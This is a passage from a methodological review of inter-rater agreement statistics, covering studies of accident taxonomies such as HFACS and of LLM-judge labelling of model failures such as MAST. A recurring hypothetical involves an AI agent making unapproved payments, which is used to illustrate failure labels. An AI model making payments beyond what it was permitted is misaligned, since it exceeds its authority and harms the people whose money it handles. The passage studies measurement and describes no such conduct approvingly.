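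The gap between percentage agreement and kappa varies with the data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the high expected agreement to balanced labels, but this seems to be backwards. With two equally common labels, expected agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The published figures imply an expected agreement of about 69%, which suggests that one label was much more common than the rest.

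### Several raters, missing labels and several labels per case

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters. For each case, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters choose "tool error" and the third chooses "rule broken", one of the three pairs agrees, so the case scores 1/3. The average over all cases replaces *P*<sub>o</sub> in the formula, and the expected agreement comes from how often the whole group used each category. As James notes, every case must have the same number of labels, but different people can label different cases.

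Krippendorff's alpha can handle gaps. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the cases. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the full formula, which counts pairs of labels. A case with only four of ten possible labels still supplies pairs, so it can be kept. This is why *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used alpha to assess ten physicians together when some of their ratings were missing.

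For two raters with no missing labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's label frequencies separately. In Gwet's example, alpha is 0.50 and kappa is 0.51. James describes the two as mathematically equivalent in this case, but an earlier edition of *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* more accurately groups alpha with Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels.

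A trace can also need several labels, like the refund that involved both a failed approval request and a broken rule. The simplest approach is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management* (Ross and Plunkett, 2004) describes a British railway database that stores its codes this way, with a 1 or a 0 for every code in every incident. Averaging percentage agreement across the categories is much less informative. If two raters using a taxonomy of 14 categories each applied every category to a random 5% of traces, their average agreement would be about 90% by chance. Alternatively, alpha can use a measure of distance between sets of labels, so that if one rater chooses "tool error and rule broken" and the other chooses only "rule broken", they partially disagree.

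None of this helps when many raters judge a single case, since kappa needs variation between cases. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, developed the within-group index for that design:

*r*<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − *s*² / σ², where σ² = (*A*² − 1) / 12

*s*² is the variance of the raters' scores, *A* is the number of points on the scale, and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose every point equally often. In one of their examples, ten judges spread themselves almost evenly over a five-point scale. The variance of the scores is 1.73, close to the expected 2.0, so the index is only 0.13.

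Accident researchers also use the index for yes-or-no codes. O'Connor, for example, used 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. With two options, σ² is 0.25, and if a proportion *p* of a large group marks the code, the index is about (2*p* − 1)². If 70% of raters mark a code, the index is only 0.16. For a code that applies, 0.6 is a demanding standard because about 89% of raters must mark it.

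The index is very lenient for rare codes. If every rater marked a random 5% of codes without reading the accident report, it would average about 0.81, because its baseline assumes that raters mark half the codes at random, rather than the share they actually mark. James and colleagues warned of a related problem with response bias. When judges share a tendency to give the socially desirable answer, their scores cluster and the index rises without true agreement. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, adds that it can be difficult to choose a better baseline than equal use of every point on the scale. He also questions resetting negative values to zero. If half the judges give 1 and half give 5, the index is about −1, and replacing it with zero would hide the split.

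### Why matching totals prove little

Some studies compare the raters' totals for each category instead of their labels for each case, but totals can match even when the labels differ. In the refund example, both raters found five unapproved payments, so their monthly reports would match exactly, although only two of the traces they flagged were the same. Two engineers could even have identical totals while disagreeing about every trace, if one labeled the first twenty of forty traces "tool error" and the rest "rule broken" and the other did the reverse.

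Ross and Plunkett cite earlier work by Ross, Davies and Wallace on coded root causes of incidents, in which two patterns of coding had a correlation of .837 but raw agreement on individual cases was .42. High correlations are easy to obtain because if all raters use "procedure not followed" often and "equipment design" seldom, their totals for each code will correlate even if they apply the codes to different events. Ross and Plunkett therefore define reliability as agreement about individual events.

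This seems right for taxonomies that guide repairs, since an engineer who wants to fix unapproved payments has to open particular traces. Totals are somewhat useful for tracking a trend if each rater's errors stay the same from month to month. But matching totals are not evidence that the errors are stable, because the errors may cancel out in one set of traces and not in the next.

### The dispute over chance correction

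Not everyone accepts that agreement needs a correction for chance. *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) lists correction coefficients as one of three problem areas in measuring the reliability of safety taxonomies, along with correlations and the way researchers calculate and report concordance. The objection is that trained raters don't guess. They apply the definitions to the report, so when two of them reach the same decision, the scheme has worked as intended and there is no chance agreement to subtract.

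Critics who take this view prefer simpler figures. One is the index of concordance, the number of agreements divided by agreements plus disagreements. It needs a clear rule on whether to count cases that neither rater marked. For the 100 refund traces, the index is 94% with those cases and 25% (2/8) without them. Ross and Wallace have also favoured conditional probabilities, such as how often a rater marks a category when it is present (sensitivity) and leaves it unmarked when it is absent (specificity). These are easy to understand, but they require a reference answer for each case. Without one, a researcher can only report how often one rater marks the cases that the other has marked.

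The critics have some experimental support. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) argues that kappa and alpha assume raters deliberately code at random as much as possible. It found that both coefficients predicted true reliability poorly in simulations and in a controlled experiment with known answers.

Kappa can be defended even if raters never guess, because expected agreement can serve as a baseline. It is the agreement that two people with the raters' marking habits would reach if they knew nothing about the individual cases. The rater who scored 95% without opening a trace shows why a baseline is necessary. Gwet makes a similar case, describing chance agreement as a bonus that inflates the score without reflecting the merits of the method. But he thinks Cohen's formula calculates the bonus badly, because multiplying the raters' separate rates gives a probability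 of agreement only if their ratings are independent, and competent raters' labels should not be independent.

Several alternatives change the baseline. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets expected agreement at 50% for yes-or-no labels, which reduces it to 2*P*<sub>o</sub> − 1. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1, whose expected agreement falls as one label comes to dominate. The measures give very different results on the same 100 traces.

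| Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 94% | None |
| AC1 | 0.93 | Falls as the category becomes rarer |
| PABAK | 0.88 | A coin toss |
| Agreement on positive cases | 40% | None |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | Each rater's own marking rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | The raters' pooled marking rate |
| Concordance without joint absences | 25% | None |

When two raters mark the same number of cases, kappa equals their agreement on positive cases after correction for the base rate. With agreement of 0.40 on positive cases and a base rate of 0.05, kappa is (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.37. The two figures are close because the correction is small when the category is rare. So for a rare category, a low kappa usually means that the raters are finding different cases, and it is misleading to dismiss it as a quirk of the formula.

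In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three language models judged whether pairs of statements in privacy policies contradicted each other. Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 on one collection of policies. The study attributes this value to the low base rate of contradictions and reports a PABAK of 0.78 for reference. The judges found contradictions in 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% of cases. Together, these figures imply that when one judge found a contradiction, another agreed only about 54% of the time. The study warns that Fleiss' kappa assumes independent raters, while language models may share biases. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

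The critics have a stronger case when kappa is used to compare studies. Suppose two raters independently detect 80% of real cases and wrongly mark 5% of the others. If half the traces contain the failure, the raters will agree on 79% of traces and have a kappa of 0.58. If only 5% contain it, agreement rises to 89% and kappa falls to 0.33, although the raters are just as skilled. The lower kappa is still informative, because more than half of each rater's marks are now false alarms. But a lower kappa in one study doesn't show that its raters or codebook were worse.

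Supporters of chance correction also disagree about the baseline. Gwet reports Krippendorff's objection that the statistical independence assumed in Cohen's formula has little to do with how people code data. Krippendorff has also criticised work on AC1, and *Do not force agreement* (2016) replied that chance agreement should increase with the difficulty of the coding.

Recent studies of language models have handled the dispute differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design, and reports percentage agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. With two labels, PABAK is just percentage agreement on another scale, so it adds no information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also has skewed labels, but it reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges and percentage agreement. This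 is better practice, though it would be better still to publish the four counts for each category and pair of raters, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they trust.

### Small samples and verbal labels

The refund raters' kappa of 0.37 depends on very few traces, because they read 100 but marked only eight between them. If they had shared three marks instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58, and if they had shared one, 0.16. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement.

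Estimates of kappa are quite imprecise even for common categories. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three coders judged whether newspaper articles dealt with uncertainty about economic policy, and about 61% of the articles did. On 40 articles, the first pair of coders had a kappa of 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.83 and 0.90. Pooling the 120 comparisons from all three pairs gave a kappa of 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85.

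Bootstrapping is a common way to obtain such intervals. The German clinical study drew new samples from its 200 questions, recalculated agreement for each sample and took the range that contained the middle 95% of results. This method can be unstable for rare categories. About 13% of samples drawn this way from the refund traces would contain neither of the two traces that both raters marked. Gwet warns in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that researchers should not build confidence intervals from the standard error that programs commonly print for Fleiss' kappa.

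Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. James notes that not all researchers accept them, and cites Wong and colleagues, who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

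The labels also don't show which measure was used or how large the sample was. On this scale, the refund raters' agreement is "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1, and the interval for the first pair of Polish coders runs from below "fair" to "substantial". O'Connor's 0.6 came from the same scale, although Landis and Koch designed it for kappa and the within-group index has a different baseline.

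An agreement threshold is easier to defend if it is based on how the labels will be used. An engineer who reads every marked trace before changing anything can tolerate 40% agreement on positive cases, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes of her time. A company that automatically blocks an agent's payments whenever one rater marks a trace needs much higher agreement.

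## What reliability studies of human error taxonomies found

Most tests of accident taxonomies have compared pairs of specially trained raters. O'Connor instead tested 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers and would use the taxonomy at work. It was the US military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 narrow codes, called nanocodes, beneath the usual categories. Under skill-based errors, for example, a rater can choose "checklist error" or "breakdown in visual scan". Each aviator read an account of a real accident and marked the codes for the factors that had contributed to it. Fifty-eight coded an aeroplane accident and 65 a helicopter accident.

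The aviators mostly agreed on which codes did not apply, but not on which did. In the aeroplane accident, at least half of them marked each of seven codes. The most frequently marked was "breakdown in visual scan", at 77.6%, while 70.7% marked "checklist error", but these two codes scored only 0.29 and 0.16 on the within-group index. No code that a majority marked in either accident reached O'Connor's threshold of 0.6. Among the codes that most aviators left unmarked, 72% reached it in the aeroplane accident and 88% in the helicopter accident.

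The index exaggerates this contrast because it scores codes that apply more strictly than rare ones. In the helicopter accident, 87.7% of the aviators marked inadequate command oversight, but that code scored only 0.56. Many codes were also easy to reject. O'Connor points out that a rater can dismiss 35 codes at once if weather, equipment failure and illness clearly played no part. But the raw percentages still show a real problem. If 70.7% of aviators mark "checklist error", two chosen at random will disagree about it roughly 41% of the time.

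The two psychologists who supplied O'Connor's reference set chose 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators agreed with them more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes (29%) and nine of the 26 (35%). The 29% may be too high, because two of the six codes are missing from O'Connor's list of codes that at least half the aviators marked. Without those two, it would be 19%.

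However, "chance" in this comparison appears to mean a coin toss, which is a high baseline when a rater marks fewer than one code in eight. O'Connor's figures for the helicopter accident imply that, on average, 49% of the aviators marked each code the experts had chosen, and about 4% marked each code the experts had rejected. The aviators could therefore tell roughly which codes were relevant but had trouble choosing among them.

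O'Connor's main explanation is that the codes overlap. For example, the military's definition of "complacency" includes an attitude of overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. For the helicopter accident, 86% of the aviators marked overconfidence and 80% marked complacency, so at least 66% must have marked both. This overlap therefore did little to reduce agreement, but it would make one fault in a pilot's attitude appear twice in the database. His better evidence is that the aviators disagreed more about unpopular codes when a popular code belonged to the same category, as would happen if some of them had chosen a similar code instead. He thought the military could remove or merge at least a third of the codes.

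He also blames the short training. The aviators had two hours of practice with the scheme, compared with 10 to 16 hours in earlier HFACS studies, though he suspects that even extensive training might not overcome the overlap. The task was harder than a real investigation in one respect, because each aviator worked alone. A naval accident board has at least five members, who can discuss the causes and draw on many other sources.

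### The dispute over the original HFACS

O'Connor's results concern the nanocodes, which the US military added to HFACS. Supporters of HFACS argue that its original 19 categories work better. Cohen and the two developers of HFACS, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015) and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when raters had more training and users had changed the framework less.

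Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed this conclusion in a letter to the journal. By Burnham's count, eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined agreement between raters, and five of the six that had found the scheme unreliable. The sixth had only two raters. Three of the five unfavourable papers were by O'Connor and his colleagues. The review had counted these three as evidence of reliability because their overall figures were acceptable, although O'Connor and his colleagues had attributed those figures to raters agreeing on codes that clearly did not apply.

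One of these three papers, Ergai's (2013) dissertation *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, reports that 22 military officers interviewed a Navy officer about an incident and coded its causes. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.76. But this version of kappa, like PABAK, assumes that raters would agree on half of yes-or-no codes by chance, so they can score well if they agree that most codes are absent.

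Shappell replied to Burnham that nanocodes are not part of HFACS, because each organisation writes its own. He also blamed poor results on a lack of training, small numbers of accidents and tasks in which raters had to find the causes before classifying them. He is right that problems with 147 nanocodes do not discredit the 19 categories above them. But if O'Connor's papers are excluded for that reason, any favourable results in them must be excluded too, which leaves three tests of the original categories. Burnham considers two of them unfavourable. The Air Force had already stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because, Burnham says, the military's version was unreliable.

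Some studies of large numbers of accidents have reported favourable results. Ergai describes a study by Wiegmann and Shappell in which five raters classified more than 6,000 causes from 2,500 civilian accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. In another study, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded 523 accidents from Taiwan's air force, and their kappas for individual categories ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. Because these studies cover so many accidents, they measure the agreement between their own raters quite precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how well other raters would agree.

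### A test with 125 raters

Ergai's own experiment avoided this limitation by using far more raters. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) later published it in an article, also called *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They recruited 125 safety professionals at two-day HFACS workshops and asked each to classify 95 causes from real accidents, five for each of the 19 categories. Two weeks later, 59 of them classified the same causes again.

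Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of the causes (kappa 0.79) when choosing among the four levels of HFACS, such as unsafe acts or unsafe supervision, and on 69% (kappa 0.67) when choosing among the 19 categories. The raters who returned were more consistent with their own earlier choices than with each other, and chose the same level again for 90% of the causes. When Ergai removed the five raters who differed most from the rest, agreement on the categories rose by only about one percentage point, so the disagreements were not due to a few careless people.

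These results are good, but the experiment made agreement easier than it would be in ordinary use. The raters received each cause as a short statement, for example that a captain had kept fishing despite forecasts of severe weather, so they didn't have to find the causes themselves. Ergai had also tested the statements on ten graduate students and reworded those the students found ambiguous or often got wrong. Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers, and the company HFACS Inc. ran the workshops, though its instructors did not see the statements beforehand.

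The equal number of statements per category probably raised overall agreement as well. Kappa was 0.82 for the physical environment and for failures to correct a known problem, but only 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors. The other weak categories were supervisory violations (0.53), inadequate supervision (0.51) and planned inappropriate operations (0.49). In most of the industries Ergai reviewed, skill-based errors were the most common unsafe acts, and decision errors often came second. Investigators would therefore use these two categories more often than the raters in the experiment did, so their overall agreement would probably be lower.

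The answers to individual statements show how raters came to disagree. In one statement, an electrical operator was distracted by a noise outside and forgot to take transformer readings. Of the 125 raters, 44% called this a skill-based error, 30% chose the physical environment and 22% chose an adverse mental state. Each group picked a real part of the event: the forgetting, the noise or the distraction. Ergai recognised that this statement and two others combined several causes, but leaving out all three raised kappa for the categories only from 0.67 to 0.68.

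Another of the three statements described two identical monorail trains that confused their operator. Since each category had five statements, this one seems to have been written as an example of the technological environment. Only 26% of the raters chose that category, while 58% chose perceptual error. An agreement measure counts the majority's shared choice as agreement, even though it apparently isn't the category the statement was written for. The choice matters because the technological environment would suggest redesigning the trains, while perceptual error would suggest retraining the operator.

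### Raters with less training

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), a smaller study, found much lower agreement with the original HFACS, even though its raters were also given causes that had already been identified. Four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists learned the scheme from a workbook at their own pace, then coded findings from 14 incident reports. According to Ergai, the controllers agreed on 36.1% of the categories and the specialists on 34.5%. With only the four levels to choose from, agreement was 64.8% among the controllers and 56.4% among the specialists. Seven raters are too few to compare the two groups closely, but the specialists did not reach high agreement despite their expertise.

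This study should be counted only once. *Coding ATC Incident Data Using HFACS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2011) has an almost identical abstract, but it appeared in a different journal, which retracted it in January 2021. The article's web page gives no reason, but the text strongly suggests copying because it calls an earlier paper by Olsen and Steven Shorrock "this author's previous study", although neither is among the article's eight authors.

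In that earlier paper, 11 Australian air force controllers coded two incident reports with a military version of HFACS. Ergai reports that they agreed on 39.9% of the categories and 19.8% of the finer codes. Four raters also coded five reports a second time, between four and 20 months after the first, and matched their own earlier categories only 36% to 46% of the time. Even a single rater may therefore apply a category differently months later, which is a problem for an organisation that wants to track trends.

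### When raters must find the causes themselves

Investigators normally have to identify causes before they can classify them. Goode, Salmon and colleagues tested both steps in *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, using a scheme for accidents in outdoor activities such as kayaking and rock climbing. Fourteen risk managers in Australia read ten one-page reports, identified the causes and coded them. The scheme had ten broad headings, divided into narrower categories and then into 325 specific causes.

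The managers differed greatly in how many causes they found. For one report, one manager marked seven specific causes and another marked 67. The refund engineers could differ in the same way. One might list only the unapproved payment, while the other also lists the timeout, the missing check in the payment software and the company's decision to let the agent make payments. They would disagree about most of the list even if they defined every category the same way.

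Average agreement on the within-group index was 0.44 for the ten headings and 0.37 for the next level down. Goode and colleagues left out codes that nobody had marked for a report, so that agreement on codes that clearly didn't apply would not raise the averages. This was sensible, but their averages can't be compared with ones that include every code. They also lowered O'Connor's threshold from 0.6 to 0.45, since a group of 14 can reach 0.6 only if at least 13 agree.

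Some of the disagreement came from unclear boundaries between categories. When a participant misused equipment, for example, some managers coded the equipment and others coded the participant. Some managers also went beyond the reports. One marked government and regulators as causes in every accident, reasoning that the outdoor sector had no enforceable standards. This was not evidence about any particular accident, though it may be a fair criticism of the sector.

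The team then revised the scheme. Taylor, Goode and colleagues (2015), in *Which code is it?*, tested the new version with 13 human factors experts and three reports, and found much better agreement. But they had also changed the raters and the reports, so the improvement may be due as much to the experts as to the revision. The experts still confused some codes, put some of the people involved in the wrong categories and went beyond the information in the reports.

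In a later test, reported in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) again used people who work in the sector. Eleven outdoor practitioners twice coded a list of causes from four reports, using a scheme that by then had 14 broad codes and 107 specific ones. Agreement among the practitioners rose from 69% to 74% on the broad codes and from 59% to 64% on the specific codes. Their agreement with the scheme's creators on the specific codes rose from 68% to 71%. Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable or valid enough, even though it now had far fewer codes and the raters no longer had to find the causes themselves.

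Software inspections make it easier to distinguish finding an error from classifying it, because they leave a record of what each person found. El Emam and Wieczorek, in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (1998), studied a German company where two inspectors checked the same code separately and then met to compare their findings. The inspectors sorted defects into 11 classes, such as documentation, interface and memory, which the company had adapted from an IBM scheme. When both inspectors had found a defect, they usually gave it the same class, with a kappa of 0.66 for one pair of inspectors and 0.82 for another.

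But both inspectors in the first pair found only 99 of the pair's 432 recorded defects, and both in the second found only 41 of 173, so the good kappas describe less than a quarter of the defects. El Emam and Wieczorek explain that the inspectors specialised in different kinds of defect, so the small overlap does not imply carelessness. The second pair's kappa is also weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because about two-thirds of their 41 shared defects concerned documentation, and these may be easier to recognise than logic faults.

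El Emam and Wieczorek tried to account for the missing labels with a simulation. They estimated how each inspector would have classified the defects that only the other had found, and kappa almost never fell to 0.6 or below. But the simulation probably overstated how much real inspectors working separately would agree, because it relied on the class that the inspectors had agreed on in their meeting. If only one of them had found a defect, the agreed class probably followed that person's label.

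### What predicts agreement

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Raters | Categories | Who found the causes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 123 aviators | 147 | Raters | No code marked by a majority reached 0.6 on the within-group index |
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 safety professionals | 19 | Researchers | 69%; kappa 0.67 |
| Olsen | 4 controllers and 3 specialists | Original HFACS | Researcher | 36.1% and 34.5% |
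| Goode and colleagues, first version | 14 risk managers | 10 headings, 325 specific causes | Raters | 0.44 on the within-group index for the headings |
| Goode and colleagues, 2017 version | 11 practitioners | 107 specific codes | Researchers | 59%, then 64% |
| El Emam and Wieczorek | 2 pairs of inspectors | 11 | Raters, but only shared defects counted | Kappa 0.66 and 0.82 |

Comparing the rows cannot show which differences mattered. Ergai's raters, for example, had more training than O'Connor's, chose from fewer categories and did not have to find causes. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the raters and the cases stay the same.

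In these comparisons, raters consistently agreed less on finer categories. Agreement fell from 85% to 69% in Ergai's experiment when the raters moved from four levels to 19 categories, and from 65% to 36% among Olsen's controllers. Part of the fall is automatic, since two raters who choose the same category must also agree on its level. But kappa also fell in Ergai's experiment, from 0.79 to 0.67, so chance agreement does not explain all of the fall.

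Overlap between categories probably affects rater agreement more than the number of categories does, so a long list of distinct categories may produce better agreement than a short list of overlapping ones. In Ergai's experiment, the same raters, with the same training, used all 19 categories, but kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 across categories. Some statements may have been harder to classify than others, but the raters also confused particular neighbouring categories. For example, they often labelled statements about decision errors as skill-based errors. El Emam and Wieczorek found similar confusion between two classes of software defect, "data" and "assignment". When they merged the two classes, kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for the first pair of raters and stayed at 0.82 for the second.

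People recommend training more confidently than the evidence supports. Cohen and colleagues found higher agreement in studies with more training, but those studies may also have had simpler tasks or more experienced raters. None of the studies in the table randomly assigned raters to longer or shorter training. Practice without feedback seems to have a small effect at most. The outdoor practitioners improved by about five percentage points on their second attempt, but agreement on the categories in Ergai's experiment went from 69% in the first session to 68% in the second.

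It also matters whether the raters helped to build the scheme. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* describes a scheme for coding how flight crews respond when a colleague raises a safety concern. Three raters applied it to 110 cockpit transcripts they had not seen before, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. But all three had helped to refine the scheme, and they met about every two weeks during the test to discuss difficult cases. The result is therefore good evidence that a small team can learn to code alike, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could do the same from the written definitions. An organisation needs newcomers to be able to do this if its investigators change jobs or work at different sites.

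Raters who have to find the causes themselves can disagree about what the causes are as well as how to classify them. A study that supplies the causes measures only disagreement about classification. None of these studies had the same people code the same cases with and without a list of causes, so it is uncertain how much finding the causes reduces agreement, but the software inspections suggest that the reduction can be large. In the first pair of inspectors, both people independently found only 23% of the defects the pair recorded, so their agreement could not have exceeded 23% even if they had given every shared defect the same class.

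## Whether the agreement reported for language-model taxonomies holds up

Researchers often measure agreement on a language-model failure taxonomy among the people who wrote it. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, averaged over the final rounds of labelling. In those rounds, three experts read five traces at a time and revised the definitions together. Their discussions alone took about ten hours.

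This leaves open whether a newcomer could follow the written codebook, as did the flight-crew study whose raters had helped build its scheme. The experts may have settled some questions in conversation without writing the answers down. They also took the traces from the collection they had used to build MAST, so they may have already read some of them.

The sample was also small. With five traces and 14 failure modes, each pair of raters can be compared on 70 yes-or-no decisions. If about 16% of the answers are yes, a kappa of 0.88 means the two raters disagreed on about two decisions, and each further disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.05.

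Cemri and colleagues then ran another round on traces from two systems they had not used to build MAST, with the definitions unchanged, and got a kappa of 0.79. This is a better test because nobody could adjust a definition to fit the new cases. However, all the agreement rounds together covered 21 traces, so this one apparently covered only six. If the same experts did the labelling, the result shows that MAST can be extended to new systems, but whether new people can use it remains untested.

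### What the judge's 94% accuracy means

Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, to label all 1,642 traces in place of human raters. They gave it each trace, the MAST definitions and some labelled examples. Compared with the experts' labels, its accuracy was 94% and its kappa was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (recall), and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported (precision).

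The base rate follows from these figures. Call it *p*. The judge missed 23% of the failures, or 0.23*p* of all decisions. Its correct marks came to 0.77*p*, and these were 83.3% of all its marks, so its false alarms came to 0.77*p* × (1/0.833 − 1), or about 0.154*p*. Misses and false alarms together made up the 6% of decisions that the judge got wrong:

0.23*p* + 0.154*p* = 0.06, so *p* ≈ 0.156

A failure mode was therefore present in about 16% of decisions, so a judge that always answered "absent" would be 84% accurate but have a kappa of zero. In 100 traces with 14 decisions each, o1 would find about 168 of 218 failures, miss 50 and report 34 that the experts had not marked. These counts also give a kappa of 0.77, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

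Without the labelled examples, o1 had an accuracy of 89% and a kappa of 0.58. Always answering "absent" would have given an accuracy only five points lower. In this version, o1 was in much the same position as a newcomer given only the codebook. It did better with the examples, which suggests that the definitions leave out some of what the experts knew, although o1 may also have needed the examples just to understand the task.

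The validation also provides little evidence about the rarer failure modes. The judge's test set came from the 21 traces in the agreement rounds, which would contain about 46 failures at this base rate. Information withholding makes up 0.85% of MAST's recorded failures, so the expected number of examples in the test set is less than one.

### How the order of the tests changed the result

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure compositional collapse, in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. The taxonomy had three other categories. In reasoning drift, the early steps are correct but a later error spreads through the rest. In format instability, the answer does not follow a required layout. Mismodeling covered the remaining failures.

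Twelve models answered variations of eight mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the inspector, compared each of 2,316 answers with the correct one. For each type of failure except mismodeling, it quoted any evidence it found or wrote "none". Because an answer could contain evidence of several failures, a program checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that matched.

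The program checked for collapse first, and collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty made it check for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of them. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, and the study can't show whether its failures were clearer or it judged its own answers differently.

The order mattered because 50.1% of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these had evidence for both collapse and drift. Across the six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The refund company could have the same problem. If half its failed runs involve both a timed-out request and an unapproved payment, a program will report mostly tool errors or mostly broken rules, depending on which it checks for first.

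A fixed order of tests is reasonable if the builder has a reason for it, such as wanting to count the failure that does the most harm. Otherwise it is better to let a case have several labels and report how often each category appears. Beesetty did this and found evidence of collapse in 50.0% to 90.2% of failures, depending on the model. These figures don't depend on the order of the tests, but they still depend on whether the inspector could recognise collapse.

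### The same model with different instructions

To test the inspector, Beesetty asked native speakers of the eleven languages to judge 179 of the answers. The speakers agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also judged whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. On this question, they agreed with the inspector for only 50.7% of the answers (kappa 0.093).

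The inspector labelled 94 of the 142 answers as collapse and the native speakers labelled 52, but only 38 answers got that label from both. They agreed on 50.7% of the answers overall, only slightly more than the 45.7% expected by chance. The low kappa therefore reflects poor agreement, not rare categories.

When a second native speaker of each language judged the same 142 answers, the two people agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the inspector, which suggests that the category was not too vague for people to apply. Beesetty also tried two other models as judges, then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions the human judges had received.

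| Raters compared | Kappa for collapse |
|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 0.659 |
| Original inspector and native speakers | 0.074 and 0.094 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and native speakers | 0.064 and 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-32b and native speakers | −0.134 and −0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and original inspector | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the human instructions and native speakers | 0.537 and 0.636 |
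| Claude Sonnet 5 with the human instructions and original inspector | 0.197 |

With the human instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the second native speakers nearly as well as the first native speakers did, but it hardly agreed with its own earlier labels. The instructions therefore account for most of the inspector's disagreement with people. They differed in four ways:

- The inspector's definition included details that the model had invented as well as noticed.
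- The inspector had to search for every type of failure, while the people answered one yes-or-no question.
- Only the people received an example.
- The inspector's instructions told it to judge answers against the reference answer.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

The measured agreement between people may be somewhat too high. The 0.659 excludes 21 of the 142 answers, which the second group marked "unclear". Counting them all as "no" barely changes the figure, but counting them all as "yes" lowers it to 0.467. The re-instructed model was unsure about 15 more, so its figures come from 106 answers. Both groups of people also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the definition.

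DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labels matched the original inspector's more closely than they matched those of either group of people. The two models had the same instructions, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same prompt is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

Beesetty cautions that low agreement on individual cases does not necessarily make the totals wrong. Excluding one round of problems, the inspector labelled 56.5% of failures as collapse and the first group of native speakers labelled 48.2%, although the kappa between them was only 0.18. Either set of labels might have given a similar rough idea of how common collapse was. The sample was too small to test whether the models' rankings would also stay the same. The point is fair for totals, but it does not help an engineer who needs to find particular examples.

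### What a high overall figure can hide

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) studied whether quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, changes how models reason even when their accuracy stays about the same. A language model sorted 30,000 answers into six categories. Two people labelled 300 of those answers and agreed on 279, with a kappa of 0.906. Separately, two LLM judges labelled 600 answers and agreed on 71.3%.

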